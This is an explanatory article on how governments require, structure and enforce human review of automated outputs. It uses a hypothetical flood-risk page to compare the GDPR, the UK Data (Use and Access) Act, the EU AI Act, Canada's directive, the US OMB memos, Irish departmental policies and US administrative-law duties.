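# Human review of automated government outputs: norms, rules and accountability

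## What human review of an automated government output is

In public administration, human review means that a person checks an automated output and can change or stop it before it takes effect. An automated output is a decision, score, text, map or forecast that software produces and that an agency acts on or publishes, such as a refusal of benefits, a fraud score, a storm warning or the first draft of a regulation. Public agencies increasingly use software in this way, and they usually say that a person checks the result, but this can describe quite different arrangements.

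### One flood-risk page, from draft to release

Suppose a state water agency publishes a flood-risk page every Monday. On Sunday night its software collects river-gauge readings, reservoir levels and the rainfall forecast, rates the flood risk in each of the state's forty counties, and drafts a few lines of advice for each. By seven on Monday morning the draft is in a queue.

An analyst opens the draft at eight. She notices that one gauge has sent the same reading for three days. River levels almost never stay that constant, so the sensor has probably jammed. The software treated the reading as accurate and rated the county "low". She phones the county, learns that the water has reached the footbridge, changes the rating to "elevated" and rewrites the advice. The other thirty-nine counties look right to her, and she passes the draft on.

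Her manager makes sure that the page has the right date and emergency number, and that the state's emergency office knows about the changed rating. He doesn't look at gauges before he presses "release" at ten.

On Thursday a river floods a street in one of the other thirty-nine counties, where the page showed a rating of "low". Reporters and a legislator call. Somebody now has to explain how the rating came about, correct the page and face any consequences.

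The page involved three jobs: checking the content, approving its release, and answering for the result. Here the analyst checked it, the manager approved it, and the head of the agency, who had never seen it, may well have to answer for it. In a small office, one person might do all three jobs.

It is also possible that nobody does any of it. Say the agency has set a timer, so that the page goes out at ten unless someone objects, and the analyst is on leave that Monday. Nobody checks the draft and nobody approves it. On Thursday the analyst can truthfully say that she was away, the manager that the timer released the page, and the software's vendor that looking at the draft was the agency's job. (Attribution, the legal step that treats an output as the act of an agency or an official, is a separate matter.)

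Some agencies deliberately separate review from approval. At the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal earth-science agency, scientific work generally goes through peer, data, names, editorial and policy reviews before approval and release, according to USGS's *What are the basic FSP requirements for review, approval, and release*. Designated officials hold the power to approve, so a colleague's endorsement of the science does not authorize its release. USGS's *Levels of Delegated Bureau Approval Authority for U.S. Geological Survey Information Products* (2025) reserves new interpretive material, journal articles and preprints for bureau-level approval.

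Writing about AI oversight tends not to distinguish between the jobs. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, describes the safeguard that people most often propose for high-stakes AI as "human review, validation, or approval" of outputs before anyone acts on them. Because of the "or", the manager's click would satisfy that wording even if nobody had looked at a gauge that morning.

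Checking an output is also different from being accountable for it. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) imagine a lender whose software proposes actions on customers' accounts. One person reviews some three hundred proposals a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each over an eight-hour day. They argue that the lender remains responsible even when the reviewer approves a proposal, because the lender chose to deploy the software and set up the review. They offer this as a proposition because, by their account, no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation and its reviewer. Their example concerns a private firm under European and Indian data law, so it does not settle who is responsible at a state water agency, but it does show why a reviewer's approval is not enough to establish who is accountable.

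### What the reviewer does, and when

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. The analyst did all four in her hour with the draft. She saw the flat line, judged that a wrong "low" could put people in danger, decided to act, and changed the rating. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt, would have stopped her at monitoring.

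The same framework assigns different layers of oversight to different people. In its hospital example, a radiologist overrides a single result, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many results, and a governance committee limits which patient groups the hospital uses the tool for. The flood agency would need someone to notice that jammed gauges keep causing errors in the software's output, and to stop using the software on rivers with old sensors. Without that person, the analyst could keep correcting the page every Monday for years.

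An auditor who goes through the year's pages in December does useful work and may improve next year's pages, but this is not human review in the sense above, because the pages have already had their effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) classes periodic work of this kind, on logs or in audits, as "asynchronous oversight".

A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each output, and "on the loop" if they monitor the system and step in when needed. Before the timer was added, the flood manager was in the loop, because no page went out unless he clicked. With the timer, he was on the loop, because the page would go out even if he did nothing.

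*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* summarises an account by Baum and Laux, who treat being in the loop and being on the loop as different in kind. A person in the loop is "constitutive", meaning the process yields no output without them. A person on the loop is "corrective", meaning they stand outside the process and can prevent, modify or override its output. Baum and Laux place oversight on the loop, even though approving every output looks stricter. If the page cannot appear without the manager's click, the click is one more step in producing the page, and on its own it corrects nothing. In the flood page example, the analyst exercised oversight by making the phone call and giving the new rating, not by having every draft pass through her queue.

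Other writers use the terms more loosely. Darapaneni and colleagues rank in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, and add a person "over the loop", who sets the objectives and looks only at aggregate results. Usage varies partly because "human in the loop" has more than one origin. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to three fields. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses help to train the model. The flood analyst's role resembles the one in aviation, while her manager's is closer to the one in autonomous weapons. If the agency feeds the analyst's corrections back into the software, she also helps to train it.

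### Sign-off

A sign-off is a recorded approval that ties a named person to one version of an output. A manager's click is a sign-off only if the system stores the manager's name with the exact text he released. If the system stores only "status: approved", or if staff can still edit the page afterwards, the click is an approval but not a sign-off.

The USGS manual has a plain example in its own paperwork. The chapter on scientific data, USGS's *Fundamental Science Practices* (2026), carries an issue date of 1 June 2026, the signature of William Cunningham as the approving official, and a note of the 2017 chapter that it replaces. Anyone can work out who approved which text. (The data that the chapter covers include instrument outputs, so its subject is close to the flood agency's gauge readings.)

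A signature can also cover much more than one output. The main US federal instrument on agency use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management. For the uses with the highest stakes, it requires a signed "risk acceptance", in which an official accepts the risk of the use as a whole. An official who had signed one for the flood software in January would have accepted the risk of about fifty pages that had not yet been generated.

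### Rules, norms and the ground between

The analyst may have checked the page because of a rule or a norm. A rule is a written requirement that binds the agency and that someone outside the team can enforce. A norm is an expectation that staff follow because of guidance, training or habit, with no formal consequence for dropping it. Most requirements fall somewhere between the two, and four tests help to place them.

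1. **Who wrote it?** If the legislature wrote that an analyst must check the flood page, the agency cannot unwrite it. If the manager wrote it in an email, he can send another email.
2. **Who can waive it?** A waiver is an official's written permission for a system to skip a required safeguard. A requirement that the team itself can suspend in a busy week behaves much like a norm, however formal the document it sits in.
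3. **What record proves compliance?** A page that someone checked and found correct looks exactly like a page that nobody opened. Only a log can separate them. USGS tracks its reviews and approvals in a dedicated database, the Information Product Data System, as USGS's *A Brief Guide to Documenting the Review, Approval, and Release* (2025) sets out.
4. **Who can enforce it?** Candidates include a court, an auditor, a central budget office and the person whom the output harmed. For a good many requirements there is no candidate.

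The tests can give different answers for the same requirement, so they yield a scale. For example, OMB's memo requires safeguards, including human oversight, for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses where the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An office outside the agencies wrote the requirement, which puts it near the rule end of the scale. But each agency's chief AI officer can waive it after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that power. Waivers are well documented, because the officer must recertify each one every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

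The memo is vaguer about the oversight itself, calling for oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" without specifying who reviews what. Agencies must document that they follow the safeguards and must stop using AI that fails to meet them, and OMB can request the documentation. These requirements are more binding than habit but much less binding than a statute that a citizen could enforce in court. Still, an office procedure with a good log could conceivably constrain staff more in their daily work than a law that leaves no record of compliance.

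### Decisions about a person, and published material

Suppose the same water agency also uses software to sort applications for grants to raise houses above flood level, and the software rejects one homeowner's application. She gets a letter, so she knows the refusal concerns her, and if she has a right of appeal, a second person will look at her file. In its memo, OMB tells federal agencies to give people like her a timely human review and a chance to appeal in high-impact uses, "when appropriate".

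Residents don't get individual letters about the ratings on the flood page, so a family in a county wrongly rated "low" may never learn that the rating existed or that a person could have changed it. An error in the other direction is even less likely to be noticed, because people who moved their cars uphill unnecessarily are unlikely to complain. Often no affected party has a right to challenge published material, in which case the check before release may be the only one. The memo says little about checking such material. It reminds agencies to follow OMB's standards for disseminating information where they apply, and a footnote cites an earlier memo on the Information Quality Act.

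The high-impact category does not fit such material well either. If a federal agency ran the flood page, an official could argue either way about whether it was high-impact. Its subject would be public safety, which the definition covers. But readers make most of the decisions that follow from the page, and the memo's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact refers to "an agency decision or action".

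The line between the two kinds of output is not always clear. A draft regulation is published, and the public can usually comment on it before it takes effect. A flood map is also published, but it can move a particular house into a danger zone, which gives the owner reason to object. Whether the owner can challenge the map depends on the law behind it.

### How many uses there are

The US federal government's annual list of its AI uses gives some idea of their scale. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a rise of nearly 70% from 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which implies a little over 2,100 uses in 2024. Government Executive reports a 105% rise because it uses a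 2024 total of 1,757.

Part of the rise comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA's reported AI uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed what it does with AI and that it now lists research and development uses it previously left out. Without NASA, the government's total would still have risen by about 1,000. Brookings thinks clearer instructions from OMB and real growth both played a part, and warns that agencies report on themselves and are sometimes unsure what to include.

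The list is also a poor guide to how many automated outputs people encounter. It leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and every state and city. It includes uses that agencies have retired, and nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known are pilots or not yet in service. Each entry is one use, whether the software writes one page a week or scores a million claims. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report commercial off-the-shelf AI in consolidated form, so an official's use of an ordinary chatbot to draft a public notice may not get its own entry. Searches of newer federal documents are complicated by an executive order of 29 September 2026, which the Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. It requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence"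 in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents.

Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses as high-impact, or 12.3% by Brookings' count. M-25-21 requires human oversight for those, except for small pilots that the chief AI officer has certified. It requires none for the other 3,166, where other law, agency policy or staff habit determines whether a person looks at the output.

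## How agencies set review requirements, from statute to habit

A requirement to review automated outputs can come from a statute, a directive to agencies, a department's own guidance or a team's routine. Statutes are the hardest for an agency to avoid, but almost all of those that require review concern decisions about individuals. Requirements to review reports, forecasts and other published material appear mostly in departmental policies, which a department can rewrite on its own.

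### The GDPR: conditions for leaving people out

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

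Suppose the homeowner whose grant application the software rejected lives in France. If the software alone refuses her, the agency will probably need a French law that authorises it to decide this way. If a caseworker reads her file and reaches his own view, Article 22 does not apply. The article therefore restricts what an agency can do without a reviewer, but doesn't oblige it to have one. This restriction gives the agency a reason to claim that it has a reviewer.

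The easiest way to support that claim is to have somebody click "approve" on every refusal. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) says Article 22 also covers such "rubber-stamped" decisions. It summarises a post by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that drew on guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. Under that guidance, reviewers must check the system's recommendation, must not "routinely" apply it, and need the authority and competence to go against it.

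The EDPB has a similar standard for the person who reviews a decision after a complaint. As the ICO quotes it, this reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the applicant has sent. Article 22 covers a decision reviewed only after a complaint, often once it has taken effect, but not one where a caseworker read the file before the refusal.

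In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions. It ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow might count as an automated decision, even if a caseworker signs the letter.

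Article 22 does well on three of the four tests. The EU legislature wrote it, no agency can waive it, and the person affected can complain to a regulator or go to court, although EU countries can exempt their public bodies from GDPR fines. It does worse on records. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they complied, but Article 22 doesn't specify a log of each review, so the records might not show whether a reviewer read the file carefully or clicked after two seconds.

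### The UK: "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

The Act also relaxes the rules for decisions in which no human takes part, although this wording may sound stricter than the old. According to the law firm Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*, the Act largely removes the general prohibition on such decisions, keeping it only for those that use special category data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The ICO describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults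 on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026).

A British agency could therefore let software refuse the homeowner's grant, as long as it tells her about the decision and lets her make representations, have a person intervene and contest the result. If the decision drew on her medical records, the agency would need either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

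Under the Act, anyone judging whether human involvement is "meaningful" must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act gives no other guidance on the term. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* sets out a fuller test, based on whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it is applied and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. According to the ICO, the new wording confirms an existing standard, because its guidance had long required active involvement under the old Article 22.

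The ICO consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that this guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. Agencies therefore cannot waive the test, but a minister could in principle, with Parliament's approval, make regulations under which ninety seconds of review per file is enough.

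The same section of the Act sets different tests for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. The reconsideration may happen after the decision has taken effect, in which case it does not count as human review as defined here.

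For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The flood agency's timer releases the page at ten unless someone objects, so the release would seem not to be entirely automated under this definition, even on the Monday when the analyst was on leave. It would be much harder to show meaningful human involvement that day.

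### The EU AI Act: a duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an agency that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

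These articles ensure that people can override an output, but for most systems they don't require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect. The one exception is software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can lift this requirement for policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate.

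The high-risk list includes software that assesses whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, so it might well cover the homeowner's grant. An agency cannot waive Article 14, but the article does not apply if the supplier concludes that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The Act has stronger record-keeping rules than the GDPR, because high-risk systems must log events automatically and the agencies that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

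None of these duties binds an agency yet. The duties for the listed uses, such as benefits and policing, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law on 2 August 2027. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

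### Canada: a score decides how much human involvement is necessary

The next level below statute is the directive, which one part of government issues to the rest. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, comes from the Treasury Board, the ministerial committee that oversees how the federal government runs.

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, describe a questionnaire that a department fills in about a planned system. Its questions cover the stakes, the policy area, what the software can do and how easily someone could reverse its decisions. The answers produce a risk score, which two pages of questions about mitigation can then lower. The final score places the system at one of four impact levels. Many questions have a text box for an explanation, but the explanations don't count towards the score.

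Systems at higher levels must meet stricter requirements, such as those for peer review, notice and training. Software can make the decision without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. An assistant deputy minister approves systems at Levels I and II, the head of the department approves those at Level III, and the Treasury Board approves those at Level IV.

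Friedler and Selbst point out that this scoring lets a department trade one kind of risk or mitigation against another. If a department's answers about mitigation bring a system down from Level III to Level II, a human no longer has to make the final decision. No official has to grant a waiver, but the department must publish the completed questionnaire, so outsiders can see how it reached its score.

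### The United States: M-25-21 and the memo before it

The closest US federal equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). Friedler and Selbst call such memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into steps that very different agencies can follow. The AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act direct OMB to issue such guidance, so an administration can rewrite the memo more easily than it can do without one.

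For AI to count as high-impact, its output must serve as "a principal basis" for a consequential decision or action that affects at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
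- strategic assets or resources

The memo does not define "principal basis", though the word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, which is an important difference from the GDPR. If a caseworker properly reads each file, Article 22 does not apply to a French agency, but a US federal agency could still have to follow all the memo's safeguards.

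This test applies only to software that meets the memo's definition of AI, which excludes systems that only follow rules people have defined. If the flood software only compares gauge readings with fixed thresholds, the memo would not cover it even if a federal agency used it, however wrong its ratings were.

For high-impact uses, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment and prepare plans to reduce its risks.
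2. Complete an impact assessment. A person in the agency who did not help to develop the system reviews it, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
3. Monitor the system for harmful effects, with periodic human review "where feasible".
4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe when practicable.
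6. Give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

An agency could reasonably read "suitable" oversight as a person approving every output, or as a person watching a dashboard.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024), which lasted about a year, was more specific. Agencies had to identify the decisions and actions that AI could not take without additional human oversight. The memo explicitly required training to combat automation bias. People had to review each covered system at least once a year and after significant changes. For uses that affected people's rights, agencies also had to notify individuals of adverse decisions and, where practicable, let them opt out in favour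 of a human. M-25-21 keeps periodic review but drops the yearly minimum, and it has no counterpart to the other requirements.

Friedler and Selbst still find more continuity than change. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working at the White House, so she has some stake in its legacy. The new memo has roughly 9,700 words, compared with 14,700 in M-24-10, and they admit it is often hard to tell a policy change from an edit for length. But they think the removal of notice and opt-out shows a move away from individual rights. Cutting for length might explain why the new memo omits automation bias. It is a less convincing reason for the missing list of decisions, because "suitable" oversight doesn't commit an agency to deciding in advance where software must wait for a person.

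The test for granting a waiver has the same wording in the new memo as in M-24-10, so waivers have changed less than some accounts suggest. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the new standard broader and more permissive, and quotes the phrase "an unacceptable impediment", which M-24-10 also used.

Agencies can now more easily keep a use out of the high-impact category. Both memos list purposes for which agencies must presume that AI needs safeguards. M-24-10's lists covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, whereas M-25-21's covers only AI that is a principal basis for it. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide, based on a documented risk assessment, that a listed use didn't meet the definition, and the officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21,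 "an appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB gets the document if it requests it. The agency must still normally publish a summary.

M-25-21 also has an exemption for pilots, which Langevin identifies as new. A pilot must be small and short, the chief AI officer must certify it, and people should be able to opt in or out when possible. Agencies must apply the minimum practices to pilots only where practicable. Because of this exemption and the narrower category, an agency that wants less oversight may not need a waiver.

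### Ireland: one government, many policies

Departments also write their own policies. In Ireland, these deal directly with the documents officials produce. In April 2026, The Irish Times reported ministers' answers to questions from Ged Nash, a Labour member of parliament, about their departments' use of AI. The departments' policies differed widely, even though the government had published guidelines for state employees the year before.

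Agriculture does not permit AI for policy documents, speeches, answers to parliamentary questions, press releases or other official documents. Foreign Affairs has a similar ban. Health bars staff from using generative AI for official work by default, but it can approve a business case after a risk assessment. Finance's strategy, which it describes as interim, allows AI as an aid but not to generate official content.

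Other departments are more permissive. The transport department prohibits using AI to draft answers to parliamentary questions or to representations from the public, but lets it write first drafts of some official documents, which staff then review, edit and approve. The enterprise department lets staff use AI in most situations where it makes work more efficient, including for first drafts, and holds them "100 per cent responsible" for the result. The children's department requires human oversight of any AI-assisted drafting and requires staff to disclose AI-generated content.

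Some answers describe a practice without setting a rule. The Minister for Justice replied that his department does not use AI to write speeches, social media posts or parliamentary answers, but nothing in his answer prohibits officials from doing so. Agriculture's answer, "not used or permitted", describes the practice and also states a rule against it.

Departments under the same minister can differ in how they use AI. Darragh O'Brien heads both Transport, which accepts AI first drafts, and the climate and energy department, which reported that it does not currently use AI. The arrangements for a press release about electric buses could therefore depend on which department issued it.

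The Irish policies fall near the norm end of the scale on all four tests. Each department wrote its own and can change it, and several were drafting or updating theirs when the ministers answered. None of the reported answers describes a log that would show whether anyone had checked a particular document. Transport comes closest to a sign-off, since its staff approve each final text, but the minister did not say whether the department records who approved which version. On enforcement, a member of parliament can ask the question again next year and embarrass a minister whose department has not kept to its policy, but this pressure depends on somebody finding out about the breach.

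### Requirements that nobody wrote down as requirements

Some checks are habits that not even a departmental policy requires. Suppose the flood agency has no policy on its Monday page, and the analyst phones the county about the jammed gauge because a slide in her induction training read "Query any gauge that has not moved for 24 hours." She sees the call as part of the job. Two years later, someone shortens the training to fit into a morning and cuts the slide, so the next analyst never hears about stuck gauges. The check ends without anyone deciding to abolish it, and the agency would have trouble saying when it ended.

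Training slides can matter even where a formal instrument applies. M-25-21, for example, doesn't describe what a reviewer should look at. If an agency's own policy repeats the memo's wording, the slides may be the reviewer's only written instructions.

A review requirement can also exist only as a software setting. If a queue holds a page until a manager clicks "release", the manager cannot skip that step, however busy he is. In that respect, the setting constrains him more tightly than most memos would. But the queue's administrator could replace the click with a timer in a few minutes, without consulting a lawyer or telling the public. The software may also log every click, which would leave a better record than a policy would, even if no one ever wrote down that the click was required.

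The last kind of requirement exists only in a press statement. After a bad flood, the agency's press officer tells reporters that "a hydrologist reviews every forecast". This may be true that week, but the hydrologists may never see the statement, and it can stay on the website long after they have moved to other work. Residents then rely on a check that no one in the agency considers part of their job.

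An agency that publishes a commitment can find it harder to drop. In English law, a public body must normally follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to. The UK Supreme Court applied this rule in *Mandalia* (2015) in favour of a visa applicant who had not known about the policy. But he was challenging a visa refusal, and a resident who read a wrong rating on a web page would have a much harder case. A court also might not treat a remark to reporters as a policy.

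### Which instruments reach published material

Article 22 and its British replacement do not cover the flood page. The law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* explains that the British provisions apply only when a system makes a significant, solely automated decision about a person. The ICO proposes to read "decision" broadly, but a rating for a whole county is still not about a person. A map that moves one family's house into a danger zone comes closer to being a decision about a person. Canada's directive covers administrative decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, so it also excludes an ordinary forecast or report.

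M-25-21 covers only some published material, and the flood page is a borderline case. The memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes crime forecasts in law enforcement, but doesn't name flood forecasts or reports for the public. It includes translation when the translated response is legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency decision. Under the memo, agencies "should" also adopt a policy on generative AI, with safeguards and oversight. Such a policy would cover a chatbot's draft of a public notice, but each agency writes its own.

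The AI Act's high-risk duties don't cover ordinary reports and forecasts either, but Article 50 of the Act does. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The duty doesn't apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A European flood agency could therefore publish its software's advice unreviewed if it labelled the advice as AI-generated. Like Article 22, Article 50 makes human review a way to avoid another duty. The Irish policies are the only instruments discussed here that directly restrict how officials produce published documents, and they are among the easiest to change.

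| Instrument | Who wrote it? | Who can waive it? | What record proves compliance? | Who can enforce it? | Does it reach published material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | EU legislature | No agency, but EU or national law can authorise automated decisions | No set log; the organisation must be able to show compliance | Regulators, courts, the person affected | No, unless it amounts to a decision about a person |
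| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | UK Parliament | No agency, but ministers can define "meaningful human involvement" with Parliament's approval | No set log; the organisation must be able to show compliance | ICO, courts, the person affected | No, unless it amounts to a decision about a person |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | EU legislature | No agency, but a supplier can conclude that a system is not high-risk | Automatic system logs | National authorities, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not ordinary reports or forecasts; Article 50 requires a label or human review |
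| Canada's directive | Treasury Board | Treasury Board; a department's own answers also affect the level | Published impact assessment | Treasury Board | No, unless it amounts to an administrative decision |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | OMB | The agency's chief AI officer | Signed impact assessment; public summaries of waivers | OMB | Only if the output is a principal basis for a consequential decision or action |
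| Irish departmental policies | Each department | The department | None that ministers described | The department; members of parliament can question the minister | Yes |
| Slides, software settings, press statements | Trainers, administrators, press officers | Usually the same people | Sometimes a log of clicks | Usually nobody | Sometimes |

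## The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules argue that human review lasts only where the law requires it and someone outside the agency can enforce that requirement. Their most detailed arguments concern US federal regulations, which agencies have begun to write with the help of large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Courts can already strike down a regulation if the agency's reasoning is poor. Many of the supporters are lawyers at advocacy groups that object to how the Trump administration uses AI to repeal regulations, but the requirements they want would also bind later administrations.

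### Why a norm might not last

Agencies are always under pressure to save time, and little in government counters that pressure. A company that cuts its checks too far might lose customers. Agencies face no such market constraint, the economist Ben Zipperer argued at a panel in July 2026, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). The flood agency would save an hour of its analyst's time each Monday it skipped the review, while a serious error might come to light only once in several years.

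The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's now disbanded cost-cutting unit, planned for very little human review. In 2025 it proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations and save "93% of Man Hours". A person would have had 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal, according to Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* (2026). Lawyers would have spent 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule, according to Dooling's *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*.

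A norm also depends on people who care about it. The flood agency's check on stuck gauges lapsed after someone cut the training slide that taught it. Formal instruments that depend on one office-holder can disappear in a similar way. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required agencies to adopt new guidelines and employ AI officers, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day in office, as Skerry (2026) recounts in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen. He would have needed Congress to remove a requirement in a statute.

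A norm is also of little use to people outside the agency. A resident who learned that staff had ignored the slide could complain to the agency or a newspaper, but she would probably struggle to base a lawsuit on it.

The public has more leverage over federal regulations, because agencies must respond to significant comments on their proposals. The policy group Governing for Impact relied on this duty when it asked the federal personnel office whether it had used AI to write a proposed rule, what prompts it had used and how staff had checked the results. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* argues that agencies probably must give a reasoned response to comments that make legal and policy arguments for disclosure. Student Defense (2025), a legal advocacy group, sued the Education Department over its alleged use of AI to review and answer public comments.

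Finally, a court or an auditor needs a standard to test the agency's conduct against. Judges cannot observe why officials really made a decision, so they review the procedure instead, as Arvind Salem explains in The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026). A specific procedure is easier to check. Almost any arrangement might count as the "suitable" oversight in OMB's memo. If a rule instead required a named engineer to read every technical comment before publication, an auditor could ask for the names and dates.

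### The duties that US agencies already have

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure for federal regulations. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and then publishes a final rule that responds to the significant ones (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, 2026).

Suppose a federal agency wants to repeal a rule that dams must sound a siren before they release water, because it thinks text alerts would be enough. The owner of a campsite downstream comments that her valley has no mobile signal. The agency has to consider her comment and answer it, because it challenges an assumption central to the plan.

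The APA also requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court listed the typical errors: relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, contradicting the evidence, and giving an explanation so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of view could account for it. The road-safety agency in that case had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without considering whether to require airbags alone. The dam agency could lose for a similar reason if it repealed the siren rule without considering places that have no signal.

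These duties are close to the rule end of the scale. Congress wrote them, the agency has to publish its reasons, and people harmed by a regulation can generally sue. An agency can skip the comment period for "good cause", but a court can reject its explanation. But the duties do not mention AI, and they would not help readers of the flood page, because an ordinary forecast does not go through notice and comment.

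### Ascher and Lewis's minimum standards

Ascher and Lewis, who work at Governing for Impact, consider what these duties would mean if a language model chose a policy, wrote the justification and answered the comments, and officials merely rubber-stamped the result. They think the law can plausibly be read to require "substantive human involvement" of four kinds:

1. **Justify the tool.** Courts already expect agencies that use mathematical models to explain their assumptions and methods, and to defend them when someone challenges them. By the same logic, the dam agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the language model, how it checked the output, and why it thinks the results are reliable.
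2. **Deliberate and give reasons.** The APA lets an agency issue a rule only after "consideration of the relevant matter presented". In their view, an agency that allows 12 minutes to approve a policy chosen by a model has abdicated this duty. It also risks a finding that its stated reasons were "contrived" to support a decision it had already made.
3. **Consider the comments.** The federal appeals court in Washington has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. A model might file the campsite owner's letter under "general safety concerns" and draft a reply about the benefits of text alerts. Unless someone reads the letter, no official will learn that the alerts wouldn't reach her guests. DOGE's plan allowed 0.01 seconds of review per comment, or about 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.
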